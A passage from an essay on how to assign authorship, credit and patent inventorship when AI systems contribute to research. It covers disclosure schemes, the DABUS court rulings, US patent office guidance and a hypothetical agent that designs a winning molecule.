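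A machine has no use for authorship that exists to reward and train people, but leaving it out makes the record less accurate if authorship is meant to tell readers where an idea came from. One of the declaration's authors, whom Harris quotes anonymously, complains that OpenAI's staff are cleverly offering to take "all responsibility and no credit". A reader of the newsletter argues, conversely, that a company that wants the credit for its model's good results should also accept liability for the bad ones.

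### Splitting credit from accountability

Much of the difficulty arises because a paper's author list is used both to show who is accountable for the paper and to credit those who did the work. A paper could instead list the people accountable for it and state separately who or what did each part. ICMJE already encourages journals to publish each person's contributions, and the ACM recommends a standard set of roles called CRediT, which includes designing the method, analysing the data and writing the first draft. The descriptions of these roles do not require the contributor to be human.

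Agents4Science tried a version of this by requiring authors to rate the AI's share of four parts of the work (developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing) on a scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, also wants authors to disclose AI use by function, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. He would then give people no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand. But those tools keep improving, so a year's work could lose its value when a company releases a better model. In a laboratory, his rule would probably shift credit from the scientists who design experiments to the people who find leaks and repair machines.

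In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure of AI use. He includes such a disclosure in the essay, stating that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself.

Such a statement for the protein study would credit GPT-5 with the mixtures and Ginkgo's staff with the robot protocols and materials. Readers could trust it more if a provenance record backed it up, because authors have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide the AI's role.

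In *Decentring the discoverer* (2022), the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi argue that traditional accounts of discovery look for one agent who did all of the work, or at least the important part. These accounts struggle when AI is involved, and Clark and Khosrowi think they struggle with purely human discoveries too. They propose instead that a collective makes a discovery, and that its members contribute in different ways and to different degrees.

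Robin's work on eye disease fits the collective view well. Robin proposed the drug and people tested it, so there may be no good way to say which of them was the discoverer. Bisht and colleagues observe that even in the best-known AI discoveries, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. But the collective view does not determine how much each contribution was worth. A prize committee could perhaps accept that, but patent law requires specific people to be named as inventors.

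### The DABUS cases

For a limited time, a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and that right belongs first to the inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether a machine could be the inventor. Starting in 2018, he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both.

| Place | Result |
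|---|---|
| United States | A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023 and held that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to the patents |
| European Patent Office | Its appeal board refused the applications in 2021 |
| Australia | A judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022 |
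| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice rejected DABUS in 2024 but let Thaler name himself, with a note that he had used it |
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent in 2021, without examining whether the invention deserved one |

In these rulings, the courts decided that nobody may name a machine as inventor, but they did not rule out patents for inventions made with AI's help. Thaler had insisted that he was not the inventor, and the UK Supreme Court remarked that the result might well have been different if he had claimed to have invented the products using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

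The US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. It borrowed a test for joint inventors, under which each person had to have contributed significantly to the invention. The office replaced that guidance in November 2025. The current version treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or software, and the only test is whether a person conceived the invention.

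Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in the inventor's mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough, but the inventor need not run the experiment that proves the idea right. A 1994 case concerned patents on the HIV drug AZT. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using the drug against the virus, and government scientists tested it for them. The appeals court held that, for most of the patents in dispute, the company's scientists had completed conception before the tests, so the testers were not joint inventors.

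### An agent that picks the winning compound

Suppose a biochemist asks an agent to find a molecule that blocks an enzyme in a parasite. A colleague designs the test, and an engineer connects the agent to the lab's robots. The agent then designs new molecules in a closed loop for six weeks, without anyone approving them, and molecule 417 works. The biochemist reads the result the next morning and repeats the test by hand.

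All three people could be authors of the paper if they helped write it, approved it and accepted responsibility for it. The agent would appear in the methods section. That byline would meet the journal's requirements, but it would conceal that none of the three thought of molecule 417, so the paper should also state that the agent designed the molecule.

The patent depends on what the people had in mind before the agent started. These are likely answers under US law, not settled ones:

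| What happened | Who might be the inventor |
|---|---|
| The biochemist drew 500 molecules and knew how to make them; the agent only chose the order of the tests | The biochemist, for much the same reason as in the AZT case |
| The biochemist described a family of molecules, and the agent designed 417 within it | Perhaps the biochemist for the family, but doubtful for 417 itself |
| The biochemist supplied only the goal | Possibly nobody |
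| The agent designed 417, and a chemist altered it so that it would dissolve in water | The chemist, for the altered molecule |
| Molecule 417 was already a known compound in the laboratory's library | Nobody for the molecule; for its new use, whoever conceived that use |

The colleague who designed the test and the engineer who connected the robots have weak claims in every row, because neither had a definite idea of the molecule. Owning or building the agent does not strengthen a person's claim either.

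The third row is the hardest case. The biochemist could argue that the agent is only an instrument, so the first person to read and understand its result was the first to have the complete idea. A rival could answer that she learned of the molecule but did not conceive it. The guidance compares AI to laboratory equipment, which supports the first argument, but its definition of conception favours the second. The comparison is also imperfect, because a spectrometer may reveal what a chemist has made but does not design the molecule.

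A US patent can't be valid without a human inventor, so the company might keep the molecule secret or be tempted to exaggerate what its biochemist did. The patent office normally presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, so the exaggeration might go unnoticed until a competitor challenged the patent in court. The competitor would probably ask for the agent's logs. A detailed record of the agent's work would make the scientific paper more honest, but it could also lead a court to invalidate the patent.
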